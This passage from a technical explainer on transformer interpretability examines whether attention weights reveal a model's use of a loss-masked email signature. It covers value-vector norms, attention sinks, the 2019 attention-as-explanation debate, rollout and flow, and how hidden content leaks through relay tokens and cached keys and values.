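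Kosireddy and Lucas fine-tuned the same GPT-2 on the same emails for three epochs (passes through the data), with and without a mask on the signature. These models are the right pair for measuring how the mask affects attention, but Kosireddy and Lucas compared only the models' generated text, so that effect remains unmeasured in their setting.

The two runs should use the same starting model, data order and settings. They can still differ if the code divides the total loss by the number of tokens with a loss. Masking 20 tokens in a 100-token text then raises each remaining token's weight from 1/100 to 1/80. Summing the losses, or dividing by 100 in both runs, avoids this. Repeating each kind of run with different random seeds shows how much attention shares vary when the mask stays the same. Comparing the models on the same held-out texts, as Yuan and colleagues did for the loss, removes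 much of the variation between texts.

Starting both runs from the same pretrained model also makes it reasonable to compare them head by head, for example head 3 in layer 7 of each. If researchers train both models from scratch with different random initial weights, the same function may end up in different heads, so a head-by-head difference means little.

### Averaging over heads, and searching them

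Suppose that at "Hi", one of GPT-2 small's 144 heads gives 0.90 of its attention to the signature and the other 143 give it 0.05 each. The average over heads is 0.056. Without the specialised head it would be 0.050, a difference too small to notice in a chart.

A grid with one cell per layer and head shows specialised heads that an average can hide. Such heads are common in GPT-2 small. Vig and Belinkov found one that gave 43% of its attention to nouns, compared with an average of 21% across heads. For 13 of the 16 parts of speech they examined, at least one head gave more than double the average share. The model has 144 heads, so the grid fits easily in one figure.

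Some explanation methods average over layers and heads on purpose. *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, sets negative gradients to zero, and averages the products over all layers and heads. Multiplying by the gradient reduces the contribution of heads whose weights hardly affect the output. But the method still gives only one score for each pair of tokens, which doesn't show which head produced it, and setting negative gradients to zero discards attention that makes the chosen output less likely.

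Searching for the one head that attends most to the signature has the opposite problem, because some heads will look special by chance. If each of 144 heads has a 5% chance of doing so, about seven will, and if the heads were independent, the chance of finding at least one would be over 99.9%. Repeating the search at all 50 positions of the reply makes a false positive even more likely. Choosing the head on one set of emails and measuring its share of attention on another removes this selection bias. So does running the same search on the weather report and comparing its best head with the signature's.

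For each grammatical relation, Clark and colleagues searched for both the most accurate BERT head and the most accurate fixed rule, such as always choosing the next word. For direct objects, the best head was right 86.8% of the time and the best rule 40.0%. For nouns that modify other nouns ("phone" in "phone number"), the best head was right 70.4% of the time, but a rule that uses only word position was right 70.2% of the time.

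A head found by searching also needs to be tested on different text. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) ran GPT-2 small on 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens again, and scored attention patterns to check heads that seemed to respond to repetition. Random text has no topic or grammar, so there are fewer other explanations for the pattern. An equivalent test for the assistant would use a signature with an invented name and address, in emails on subjects not used in the search.

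If attention were spread evenly, the 20-token signature would get 20/100 of it at the start of the reply and 20/200 a hundred tokens later. Its raw share can therefore halve even if the head's attention to it relative to other tokens stays the same. Dividing the raw share by the even share at each position before averaging corrects for this. Many heads also tend to give more attention to a nearby signature than to a distant one, so comparisons are fair only between signatures at similar distances.

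Leaving out the first token makes the adjusted shares unstable at positions where that token takes nearly all the attention. Suppose one position gives the signature 0.10 of the 0.40 left over, and another gives it 0.008 of the 0.01 left over. The adjusted shares are 0.25 and 0.80, and their mean is 0.53, even though the second position gives the signature almost no attention. Summing the attention across positions before dividing gives 0.108/0.41, or 0.26. Vig and Belinkov summed first in this way when they calculated shares for parts of speech. When they measured how widely heads spread their attention, which requires rescaling at each position, they left out positions that gave the first token over 90%.

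## Why an attention weight is not a measure of influence

An attention weight is the share of a value vector that a head copies. It doesn't measure the vector's length or content. Suppose a head gives 0.7 of its attention to a comma and 0.1 to "Anna" in the masked signature. If the vectors it adds to the residual stream have lengths of 0.1 for the comma and 2 for "Anna" before weighting, the comma contributes 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 and the name contributes 0.1 × 2 = 0.20. The name's contribution is nearly three times as large, although its attention weight is one seventh of the comma's.

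### The length of what a head copies

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring this length. Let $x_j$ be the vector that enters the attention part at position $j$. A head multiplies it by a value matrix and then by an output matrix, and one function covers both steps:

$$f(x_j) = (x_j W_V + b_V)\, W_O .$$

The head adds $\sum_j a_{ij} f(x_j)$ to the residual stream, and token $j$'s part of that sum has length $\lVert a_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$. In GPT-2 small, each head's $W_O$ is 64 of the 768 rows of the layer's output matrix.

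They applied the measure to BERT, using the Wikipedia texts in which Clark and colleagues had found heavy attention to the separator token. Most of that attention added very little to the head's output. The more weight the separator got, the shorter its vector tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the two largely cancelled out. The correlation was −0.25 for commas and periods and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. This supports Clark and colleagues' guess that a head attends to the separator when it has nothing useful to copy.

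Attention weights are a better guide to influence for ordinary words. Within one head, vector lengths typically stayed within about 22% of the average, so a word with a weight of 0.3 will usually contribute more than a word with a weight of 0.05. Rare words had longer vectors than common ones (a correlation of 0.75 with frequency rank) but did not get larger weights. If GPT-2 behaves the same way, a signature's attention share overstates the contribution of its punctuation and understates that of its surnames. In a German-to-English translation model, vector lengths matched words to their translations more accurately than weights did.

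For a whole signature, adding up the lengths token by token can exaggerate the total, because vectors that point in opposite directions cancel. The length of the summed vector, $\lVert \sum_{j \in S} a_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$, avoids this but still doesn't measure use. A head might copy a long vector that encodes only the presence of a signature and is the same for Anna and Mark. Swapping the names would then leave the head's output unchanged.

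The residual stream also matters, because the head adds its output to a vector that is already there. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, included it, along with layer normalisation, a step that rescales the vector at each position. They split the result into a part from other tokens and a part from the position's own vector, and defined the context-mixing ratio

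$$r_i = \frac{\lVert \tilde x_{i \leftarrow \text{context}} \rVert}{\lVert \tilde x_{i \leftarrow \text{context}} \rVert + \lVert \tilde x_{i \leftarrow i} \rVert}.$$

| What the estimate includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention weights | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Weights and vector lengths | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Weights, with half the total assigned to the residual stream | 48.6% | 47.9% |
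| Weights, vector lengths and the actual residual stream | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| The same, with layer normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

Attention rollout, a method for tracing attention across layers, relies on the half-and-half assumption in the third row. The measured share of context was less than half the assumed share.

The split is exact for a given run. Layer normalisation subtracts a mean, which can be shared among the parts, and divides every part by the same standard deviation. But that standard deviation depends on all the parts together, so we can't use the split to predict what would happen if one token changed.

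The 19% is also an average for a single layer of a masked language model. Kobayashi and colleagues point out that such models mostly have to reproduce tokens they are given, which makes it useful to preserve the current vector. They found more context mixing in the middle and later layers at positions where BERT had to fill in a missing word. A decoder always has to predict a token it hasn't been given, so its ratio may well be higher. GPT-2 normalises before attention instead of after it, so the formula would need adapting.

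### Attention sinks

The first token is often the most extreme example of a token with a large attention weight and a short value vector. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and to the start token otherwise. In their example, the start token had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe had the longest. So when the previous token is not an apostrophe, the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream, despite the large weight on the start token.

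They explain attention sinks as protection against over-mixing. Each attention layer replaces vectors with averages of other vectors, and after many layers the vectors at different positions could become too similar to be useful. A head that attends to a token with a near-zero value vector mixes in very little. To test this, they changed one word in a text, for example "greatest" to "best", and tracked how the vectors at other positions changed. The change spread much further through Gemma 7B when they left out the start token.

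The account predicts stronger sinks in larger models and after training on longer texts. In the Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, 46% of heads gave the first token at least 80% of their attention on average. The share was 73% at 70 billion parameters and 78% at 405 billion. Models of about 120 million parameters had almost no sinks after training on texts of 128 tokens, and many more after training on longer texts. These results fit the account but don't rule out other reasons why training produces sinks. They also suggest that a small transformer trained from scratch on short emails may have no sink to correct for.

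GPT-2 does have an attention sink, and *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) explains how it forms in the smallest version. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding. The first layer's feed-forward network turns the vector for position 1 into very large values on a few coordinates. In later layers, the key matrices use those coordinates to produce a key that matches the query bias, a learned constant in every query. Because the bias is the same at every position, it raises the score of position 1 whatever the text is about.

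They checked each step by changing it and measuring the average attention to position 1 from tokens in the second half of 40-token texts. The average excluded the first three layers and the last layer.

| Change to the model | Attention to position 1 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.563 |
| Erase the first token's embedding but keep its position vector | 0.561 |
| Remove the query bias | 0.251 |
| Set the three key coordinates to zero | 0.367 |
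| Set three random key coordinates to zero | 0.563 |
| Give position 1 the position vector of position 2 | 0.017 |

GPT-2's sink hardly depends on which word comes first, so swapping the first word of a masked prompt should leave it intact. Other architectures have sinks without one or another of these components, and Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that sinks have no single mechanism.

Removing the sink can severely worsen a model's predictions, even though the sink carries little content. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) recounts the discovery that gave the attention sink its name. To save memory, researchers had a model keep only its most recent tokens. Perplexity jumped by orders of magnitude once the first few tokens dropped out, and keeping four of them returned it to its earlier level.

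The softmax explains how a token that contributes nothing can matter so much. If a head can no longer attend to token $j$, the other weights grow until they add up to 1, and the head's output changes by

$$o_{-j} - o = \frac{a_j}{1 - a_j}\,(o - v_j).$$

Suppose the sink has weight 0.9 and a value vector of zero, while the signature and the rest of the email have weight 0.05 each. Without the sink, their weights rise to 0.5 each, and the head's output vector becomes ten times as long. Blocking attention to a loss-masked prompt that contains the sink therefore changes the output even if the model doesn't use the prompt's meaning.

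How much a model's loss rises when the start token is removed depends on how the model was trained. Barbero and colleagues trained models with a start token always in first position, then tested them without it. The loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56, and the share of heads with a sink (here, a first token that receives at least 0.3 of the head's attention on average) fell from 91% to 0.05%. Models trained without a fixed start token used whichever token came first as the sink. About 65% of their heads had a sink with or without an added start token, and the loss barely changed (2.69 against 2.70).

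Not everyone agrees that sinks are empty. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* reports one reading in which a model uses the sink as a staging area for information it will collect later. *BOS Summary* (2026), which concerns models that combine images and text, cites work in which sinks carry global information that shapes the output. In a decoder-only model, the first token can't carry information about the signature, because the causal mask stops it from attending to anything after it. Its value vector is therefore the same whatever the signature contains. A sink later in the sequence could hold information about the signature.

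*One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that in diffusion language models, which need not fill in text from left to right, sinks move around and often fall on whitespace or mask tokens. A placeholder that replaces private text might attract attention in the same way, though this is speculation for GPT-2-style models.

### Different weights, the same output

Suppose a head can attend to three tokens with value vectors (1, 0) for "Hi", (0, 1) for "Thursday" and (0.5, 0.5) for "Anna". The vector for "Anna" is halfway between the other two, so very different weights can give the same output.

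| "Hi" | "Thursday" | "Anna" | Head output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | (0.5, 0.5) |

The bottom row shows the result of masking attention to "Anna" in either of the other rows. Blocking the name changes nothing here, even when it receives 0.8 of the attention.

Because attention weights must add up to 1, different weights on three tokens can produce the same output only if the tokens' value vectors lie on one line. Linear dependence between the vectors isn't enough. If the vector for "Anna" were (1, 1), it would be the sum of the other two, but the output's two coordinates would add up to 1 plus the weight on "Anna", so that weight could be calculated from the output.

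With enough tokens, different attention weights can always give the same output. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proved that for $N$ tokens and value vectors with $d_v$ coordinates, there are at least $N - d_v - 1$ independent directions in which the weights can change without changing the output. In GPT-2 small, $d_v$ is 64, so a head with 100 tokens to attend to has at least 35 such directions. Softmax weights are all above zero, so a small enough step in any of these directions still gives valid weights. If nearly all the weight is on one token, though, the possible change may be very small.

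Brunner and colleagues suggested removing the part of the weights that has no effect on the output, and called the rest effective attention. In the example, effective attention is 1/3 for each token in every row of the table. In BERT, effective and raw attention were identical for texts of up to 64 tokens and diverged as texts got longer, and the peak of raw attention to the separator in the middle layers was absent from effective attention. Effective attention weights can be negative and don't have to add up to 1. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different projection to fix this.

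The weights still have a causal role. Suppose the name changes and its value vector moves from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.5, 1.5), while its weight stays the same. The second coordinate of the output rises by 0.8 if the weight was 0.8, and by 0.2 if it was 0.2. Effective attention was 1/3 in both cases, so the raw weight better predicts the effect of a swap. Brunner and colleagues' result does rule out the claim that a head's output required the observed amount of attention to the signature.

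A head can't necessarily produce the alternative weights, because it computes scores from queries and keys, which can't produce every possible pattern. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) takes this limit into account and finds that identifiability depends heavily on the size of the key vectors. So the count of 35 free directions overstates how many alternatives are available to the head.

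### The dispute over attention as explanation

In 2019 several researchers debated whether the words with the largest attention weights explain a model's decision. They mostly studied text classifiers in which an encoder turns each word into a vector, attention takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer makes the decision. The encoder was usually a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions and carries a running vector from word to word, so each word's vector also contains information about the words around it.

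Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention explains a prediction, it should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different attention weights should lead to different predictions.

"Attention is not Explanation" compared the ranking of words by attention with their rankings by gradient and by the effect of deleting each word. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the same order, and 0 would mean no relation. For film reviews, attention had a correlation of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with deletion. For newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, the correlation with gradients was only 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. When a simpler encoder that processed each word separately replaced the recurrent one, the correlation with gradients was about 0.65 on both datasets. This suggests that the recurrent encoder caused much of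 the disagreement, since it mixed neighbouring words into each word's vector, and attention to that vector was therefore also attention to the neighbours.

Jain and Wallace tested whether different weights lead to different predictions by keeping the word vectors of a trained classifier fixed and changing only the weights. Shuffling the weights often made little difference to the prediction. They then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the prediction by no more than 0.01. For many texts, they found weights close to the maximum possible distance. In one negative review, the model attended to "waste", and the search moved the attention to "was" without affecting the prediction. Jain and Wallace argue that the two words can't both be responsible for the prediction. For patients whom the model classified as diabetic, however, changing the attention did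 change the prediction, and a few telling words seem to have determined the classification.

They acknowledge that gradients are not the ground truth about importance, that irrelevant words may have lowered the correlations, and that the attention layer might be very unlikely to produce the weights they found.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested the weaker claim that attention ranks the vectors entering the attention layer by their effect on the decision. They set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and compared the result with removing a random item. The top item usually had the larger effect. But across four datasets, neither removal changed the decision in 84 to 90% of cases. In another 8 to 12%, the decision changed only when they removed the top item. Most of these models attended to ten or fewer sentences, so removing one was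 a substantial change. Serrano and Smith think the evidence was often spread over several sentences, any of which would have been enough.

They then removed items in order until the decision changed. Removing by attention was often faster than removing at random. But in 10 of 16 models with an encoder, ordering by the gradient with respect to each weight needed fewer removals than ordering by attention for more than half of the texts. This makes sense because the gradient, $g \cdot v_j$, measures how copying more of the item's vector would affect the decision, which the weight does not measure. They conclude that attention is a noisy predictor of importance.

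Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlations but objected to the search for alternative weights. A trained model computes its attention with parameters learned together with all its others. Choosing new weights separately for each text, with no model that would produce them, removes that connection. A yes-or-no task also reduces a 179-word review to a single number, so it is to be expected that many sets of weights give the same answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter also hold that attention offers *an* explanation and doesn't have to be the only one.

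They first checked whether the classifiers needed attention. Fixing all weights to be equal barely lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy, at most 1) on several datasets. The score fell from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles and from 0.902 to 0.879 on film reviews, but it fell more on the diabetes dataset, from 0.775 to 0.706. They argue that where equal weights work just as well, altering the weights doesn't test whether attention explains the predictions.

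Next they trained a whole model to imitate the original's predictions with different attention weights. On film reviews, the new model matched the original's F1 score with clearly different attention. But a single model that had to handle every text couldn't move its attention as far from the original's as Jain and Wallace did by searching text by text.

One test used the attention weights in a much simpler model that processed each word without context. If the weights reflect which words matter, they should help this model too.

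| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Imitator | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights beat equal weights on every dataset, while the imitator's weights did much worse than the original ones on all but one. Trained attention had evidently learned something about which words matter for the task. But an attention map could correctly show which words matter for the task and still be wrong about which words the LSTM relied on.

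Wiegreffe and Pinter say the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation, which makes sense to people, or a faithful one, which describes what the model did. They advise caution to anyone who wants the one true, faithful explanation, so on that point the two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest. The company with the email assistant needs a faithful explanation, so the sceptics' results matter more to it.

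*Staying True to Your Word* (2020) objects that when a model trained to imitate another attends differently, there's no way to tell whether it has found another legitimate explanation or only a trick. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the imitation method failed to produce different attention on question answering and inference between sentences. Attention may therefore be easy to manipulate partly when the classification task is simple. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) describes attention weights as still widely used for debugging, despite the debate.

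### From text classifiers to a decoder-only transformer

The problem of mixed vectors also applies here, except in the first layer. In that layer, the vector at "Anna" contains only the token and its position, much as in Jain and Wallace's simple encoder, so attention to that position is attention to the name. In higher layers, the vector also contains information from earlier tokens, as it did in the LSTM.

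The point about redundancy also applies here. When a name appears more than once in an email, any one occurrence can be enough, just as any one of several sentences would have been enough in Serrano and Smith's texts.

The finding that equal weights work nearly as well probably doesn't carry over to decoder-only transformers. In the classifiers, the LSTM had already moved information between words before the attention layer. In a decoder-only transformer, only attention can move information between tokens, and blocking a single connection was enough to make Sharma and colleagues' bracket model fail on distant pairs.

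GPT-2's output also differs from a classifier's. A classifier's attention produces one summary of the text for one decision, and many sets of weights can lead to the same yes or no. GPT-2 outputs probabilities for about 50,000 tokens at every position. Weights that leave the top choice unchanged may still alter many of the other probabilities, so alternative weights that preserve the whole output should be harder to find.

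On the other hand, any single weight in GPT-2 is further from the output than in the classifiers, whose last attention layer fed straight into the decision. A head in layer 3 of GPT-2 small shares its layer with 11 others, and nine more layers follow, any of which can cancel its output or leave it unused. Changing the weights of one head might therefore have even less effect than changing the weights did in the 2019 classifiers, while changing the weights of all heads at once would probably break the model. The correlations of 0.37 and 0.08 can't be used as estimates for either case.

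Jain and Wallace, like Serrano and Smith, tested whether a trained classifier's prediction depends on particular attention weights by changing those weights but not the vectors that attention averages. Wiegreffe and Pinter used their imitator to test whether another model could make the same predictions with different attention weights. Swapping the signature is a different test because it changes the content, and with it both the keys and the values.

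## How content reaches the output through other tokens

Swapping the signature changes the keys and values at its own positions. In a model with more than one layer, it can also change them at later positions, so a head that doesn't attend to the signature may still receive content from it.

Suppose the loss-masked signature contains a Michigan address, a blank line follows it, and the assistant is later about to write a time zone. In layer 2, a head at the blank line copies "Michigan" into the residual stream at that position. In layer 7, a head at the last position attends to the blank line and copies that information. The assistant writes "Eastern" because of the signature, even though the last position barely attended to the signature. The blank line is a relay token, meaning a token that absorbs content from earlier tokens and passes it on to later ones. In an attention map, it would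 look much like an attention sink.

A relay token can also be inside the masked span. If heads have copied the whole address to the full stop at the end of the signature, attention to that full stop may retrieve the address, even though it looks like attention to punctuation.

*On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) calls these two routes direct and indirect connections. A position can weaken the direct connection by giving the signature less attention. On the indirect route, it can only attend more or less to the relay token as a whole, so attention weights alone can't separate the signature's contribution from the rest. A head's value matrix can partly separate them by copying some directions of the relay's vector and dropping others, but that matrix is fixed after training, so a single head can't adjust the selection from one email to the next.

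### Label words as relays

In *Label Words are Anchors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) found relay tokens in two GPT models. They studied in-context learning, where a model learns a task from a few solved examples in the prompt, without further training. A prompt might contain a film review followed by "Sentiment: Positive", another followed by "Sentiment: Negative", and then a new review followed by "Sentiment:". They hypothesized that the label words ("Positive" and "Negative") collect information from the examples in early layers, and that the last position takes it from the label words in later layers.

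To test the first half, they set each label word's attention to all earlier tokens to zero, in either the first five layers or the last five. This changed the models' predictions a great deal in the first five layers but little in the last five. Doing the same to random other words also made little difference. This control is important because cutting a word off from all earlier tokens also cuts it off from the attention sink.

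They then removed the examples and gave the model only the vectors it had computed for the label words and for formatting words such as "Sentiment:". For comparison, they ran one test with the same words as plain text and another with vectors for random words in place of the label words. The table shows how often the model chose the same label as with the full prompt, averaged over four datasets.

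| What remains of the examples | GPT2-XL | GPT-J |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Label and formatting words, as text | 51% | 53% |
| Vectors of random and formatting words | 49% | 49% |
| The same, best of 20 random choices | 58% | 71% |
| Vectors of label and formatting words | 79% | 89% |

The text and the vectors represent the same words, so the gap between 51% and 79% must come mostly from information the vectors had taken from the examples. The best random choice in GPT-J reached 71%, which suggests that other words can also pass on this information well. Vectors of the label words alone were not enough for the task. Wang and colleagues tested only classification, in models of up to 6 billion parameters. Even with the full prompt, GPT2-XL got just 52% of the answers right.

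In the later layers, the last position's attention to the label words predicted the model's choice of label fairly well (an AUC of about 0.8, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). So attention helped identify the relay tokens. But a large weight on "Positive" doesn't show which words of the review had affected the vector at that position.

### When zero attention rules out influence

Attention weights settle the question in one case. If every position after a span gives it a weight of exactly zero, in every layer and head, no prediction made at those positions can depend on the span's content.

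The proof compares two runs whose texts differ only in the signature, which has the same length in both. It assumes that the attention weights on the signature's positions, $S$, are zero in both runs.

1. Before the first layer, the vector at each position outside $S$ depends only on that position and its own token. These vectors are the same in both runs.
2. Suppose they are still the same after some number of layers. In the next layer, positions before the signature can't attend to it because of the causal mask, and positions after it give it no weight. At each of these positions a head therefore outputs $\sum_{j \notin S} a_{ij} v_j$.
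3. The values $v_j$ and the scores for positions outside $S$ are the same in both runs. The signature adds nothing to the softmax's denominator, so the weights $a_{ij}$ are the same too, and so is the head's output.
4. The feed-forward part and the normalisation work on each position separately, so the vectors outside $S$ are still the same after this layer.

Repeating steps 2 to 4 up to the last layer gives identical predictions. *HopFormer* (2026) proves the single-layer step for transformers that process graphs. *Hasse Diagrams for Attention* (2026) handles several layers by writing the mask as a table of which positions can receive information from which and multiplying the table by itself once per layer.

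The argument doesn't cover the first token after the signature, which the model predicts at the signature's last position. It also doesn't cover a signature of a different length or later text that repeats the signature. If the next message begins "Thanks, Anna", later tokens can attend to the name there.

Softmax alone never meets the condition, because the exponential of any finite score is above zero, so every token that a head can attend to gets some weight. A score 20 below the highest still gives a weight of up to about 0.000000002. A computer may round such a weight to zero (in 16-bit half precision, this happens at about 17 below the highest score), but this is very unlikely to happen at every later position in every head. Most tiny weights have no noticeable effect, but the proof requires weights of exactly zero, so only an experiment can measure the size of the effect.

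An attention mask makes weights exactly zero, so it meets the condition if it covers every later position, layer and head, but may not if it leaves any gap. *All for One* (2025) describes a mask that researchers can apply at chosen layers. If they hid the signature only from layer 5 onwards, tokens after it could already have copied its content in layers 1 to 4. Attention knockout, which blocks chosen connections in a trained model, has the same problem if it hides the signature only from the last position, because the tokens in between can still copy its content.

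Content can reach the output through other tokens only if the model has at least two attention layers. In a single-layer model, the heads copy from vectors that contain only each position's own token, so a token's content can't reach the output if its weight at the predicting position is zero.

### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to estimate how much content reaches a position through all routes together. Both start by averaging the attention weights over the heads of each layer. With $W$ for this average and $I$ for the identity matrix, which stands for the residual stream carrying each vector forward, the adjusted weights of a layer are

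$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I .$$

Attention rollout multiplies these matrices from the last layer down to the first:

$$R = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1 .$$

The entry $R_{ij}$ adds up every path from token $j$ in the input to position $i$ after the last layer. Each path contributes the product of its weights.

Take three tokens: $s$ from the signature, a relay $r$, and the last position $t$. The model has two identical layers. In each, $s$ attends only to itself, $r$ gives 0.9 to $s$ and 0.1 to itself, and $t$ gives 0.8 to $r$ and 0.2 to itself. With rows and columns in the order $s, r, t$,

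$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.9 & 0.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.8 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad
A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.45 & 0.55 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad
A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.70 & 0.30 & 0 \\ 0.18 & 0.46 & 0.36 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The direct weight from $t$ to $s$ is 0 in both layers, but the rollout score is 0.18. This score comes from a single path, in which $r$ attends to $s$ with weight 0.45 in the first layer and $t$ attends to $r$ with weight 0.4 in the second, giving 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18.

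Attention flow treats the same weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the most that could flow between $t$ at the top and $s$ at the bottom. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. Here the capacities are 0.4 and 0.45, so the flow is 0.4. The flows for $s$, $r$ and $t$ are 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6, which add up to 1.8, so they are not shares.

To test rollout and flow, Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. They replaced each input token in turn with an "unknown" token and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. In the last layer, the rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. In the first layer, raw attention did better than either (0.69 against 0.32). They also tested a version of BERT trained to classify film reviews,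 using gradients as the measure of importance, and none of the three methods had a correlation with the gradients above 0.14. Rollout can therefore be a large improvement on raw attention in the upper layers, but one good result on a small grammar task isn't enough to rely on it elsewhere.

Rollout ignores most of what happens to the content. It doesn't use the value vectors, so a long vector counts the same as a nearly empty one. It also leaves out the feed-forward layers, the differences between heads and the final step from vector to prediction. Mondal and Jagtap add that it ignores skip connections (residual connections), but the $I$ in the formula represents them, although it always sets their share to half. If attention contributed 0.2 of each vector instead of 0.5, which is closer to what Kobayashi and colleagues measured in BERT, the score in the example would fall from 0.18 to 0.03.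 With no residual stream, it would be 0.72.

*Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses words such as "influence" only for what the rollout calculation contains, not for how the model's vectors change.

In a decoder-only model, both methods are also biased towards early tokens, because the causal mask gives those tokens more chances to receive attention. Abnar and Zuidema, whose models had no causal mask, recommend correcting for the number of visible tokens before using either method on a decoder. *AtMan* (2023), which proposes a competing method, tried rollout on a generative model anyway and found large artefacts at the last two image patches in the input. It also rejects attention flow as too computationally demanding for large language models. The computation time for flow grows with the fourth power of the text's length, so doubling the length of an email thread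 makes the calculation take 16 times as long.

For the email assistant, rollout may help find candidate relay tokens. A high score for the signature doesn't show that the model used it, and softmax weights give every earlier token a positive score. Only an exact zero is conclusive, because it means no path exists.

### Hiding text after the model has read it

When a model generates text, it usually stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them. Deleting a signature's entries from this store prevents later tokens from attending to the signature. The deletion doesn't change the entries of tokens processed between the signature and the deletion, because the model computed those entries while the signature was still visible.

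Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *KVEraser*, measured the consequences in Qwen3-8B. They put two sentences into a long filler text, each assigning a number to the same random key. After the model had processed everything, they deleted the first sentence and asked for the number. Recomputing all the text after the deleted sentence gave near-perfect answers at every length from about 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. Deleting the sentence's stored entries and moving the rest up to close the gap was unreliable, as was recomputing only 15% of the later text, whether just after the deleted sentence or near the end. When deletion failed, the answers often contained extra numbers.

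The paper's solution fills the gap with learned keys and values that counteract the deleted sentence's remaining influence. On this task it worked about as well as full recomputation, even though the later tokens' entries still reflected that sentence. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that the content is gone.

Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MEMENTO*, looked for such leftovers directly. They trained reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, to divide the working into blocks and summarise each in a short text called a memento. Once the memento is complete, the program drops the block from the stored context. This acts as an attention mask that deliberately lets the memento's tokens attend to the block but hides it from all later tokens. The block's tokens still count towards the loss in training.

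In the digit-recovery experiment, the researchers inserted a random five-digit passcode into the second block of real solutions to competition problems. They ran the model over the text with the mask on and trained a probe to read the digits from the keys and values of one memento. The memento's wording was unrelated to the passcode, so the probe couldn't infer the digits from the wording. No passcode appeared in both the training and the test data, so the probe couldn't succeed by memorising whole codes. Guessing gives 10% accuracy per digit.

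| Memento probed | Could it attend to the passcode's block? | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | No, it comes before the block | 10% | 10% |
| Second | Yes | 65.2% | 71.2% |
| Third | No, the mask hides the block | 26.7% | 23.0% |

The probe scored at chance on the first memento, which is a control, so a fault in the probe is unlikely. The third memento never had access to the passcode's block, so the digits must have reached it through tokens that did, such as the second memento. The results by layer fit this explanation, because content needs two attention steps to reach the third memento and so can't appear in its keys and values before the third layer. In Qwen3-8B, the probe's accuracy was only 10.8% in the fourth layer but 26.5% in the last.

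To test whether the model uses this information, Kontonis and colleagues kept the text of every memento but recomputed its keys and values without the blocks. On 30 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 66.1% to 50.8%. They conclude that the stored keys and values carry information that the mementos' text lacks. This is probably right, but the model had trained only on mementos that could attend to their blocks, so part of the drop could come from the recomputed keys and values differing from those it saw in training.

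They found a similar leak in a four-layer toy transformer with 810,000 parameters. In its last layer, the probe recovered 26.2% of the digits from a block that the mask had hidden. The leak stayed at 17 to 19% during training while the model's accuracy on its task rose from 77% to 95%, and they take this as evidence that the leak comes from the architecture rather than from learning. The toy result is less clean than the main one because each summary is a running total of the digits, so its visible text already carries some information about earlier blocks. That could explain why the probe recovered 13.1% of the digits in the first layer, where keys and values come straight from the embeddings and attention can't have contributed.

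### A trace in a recurrent state

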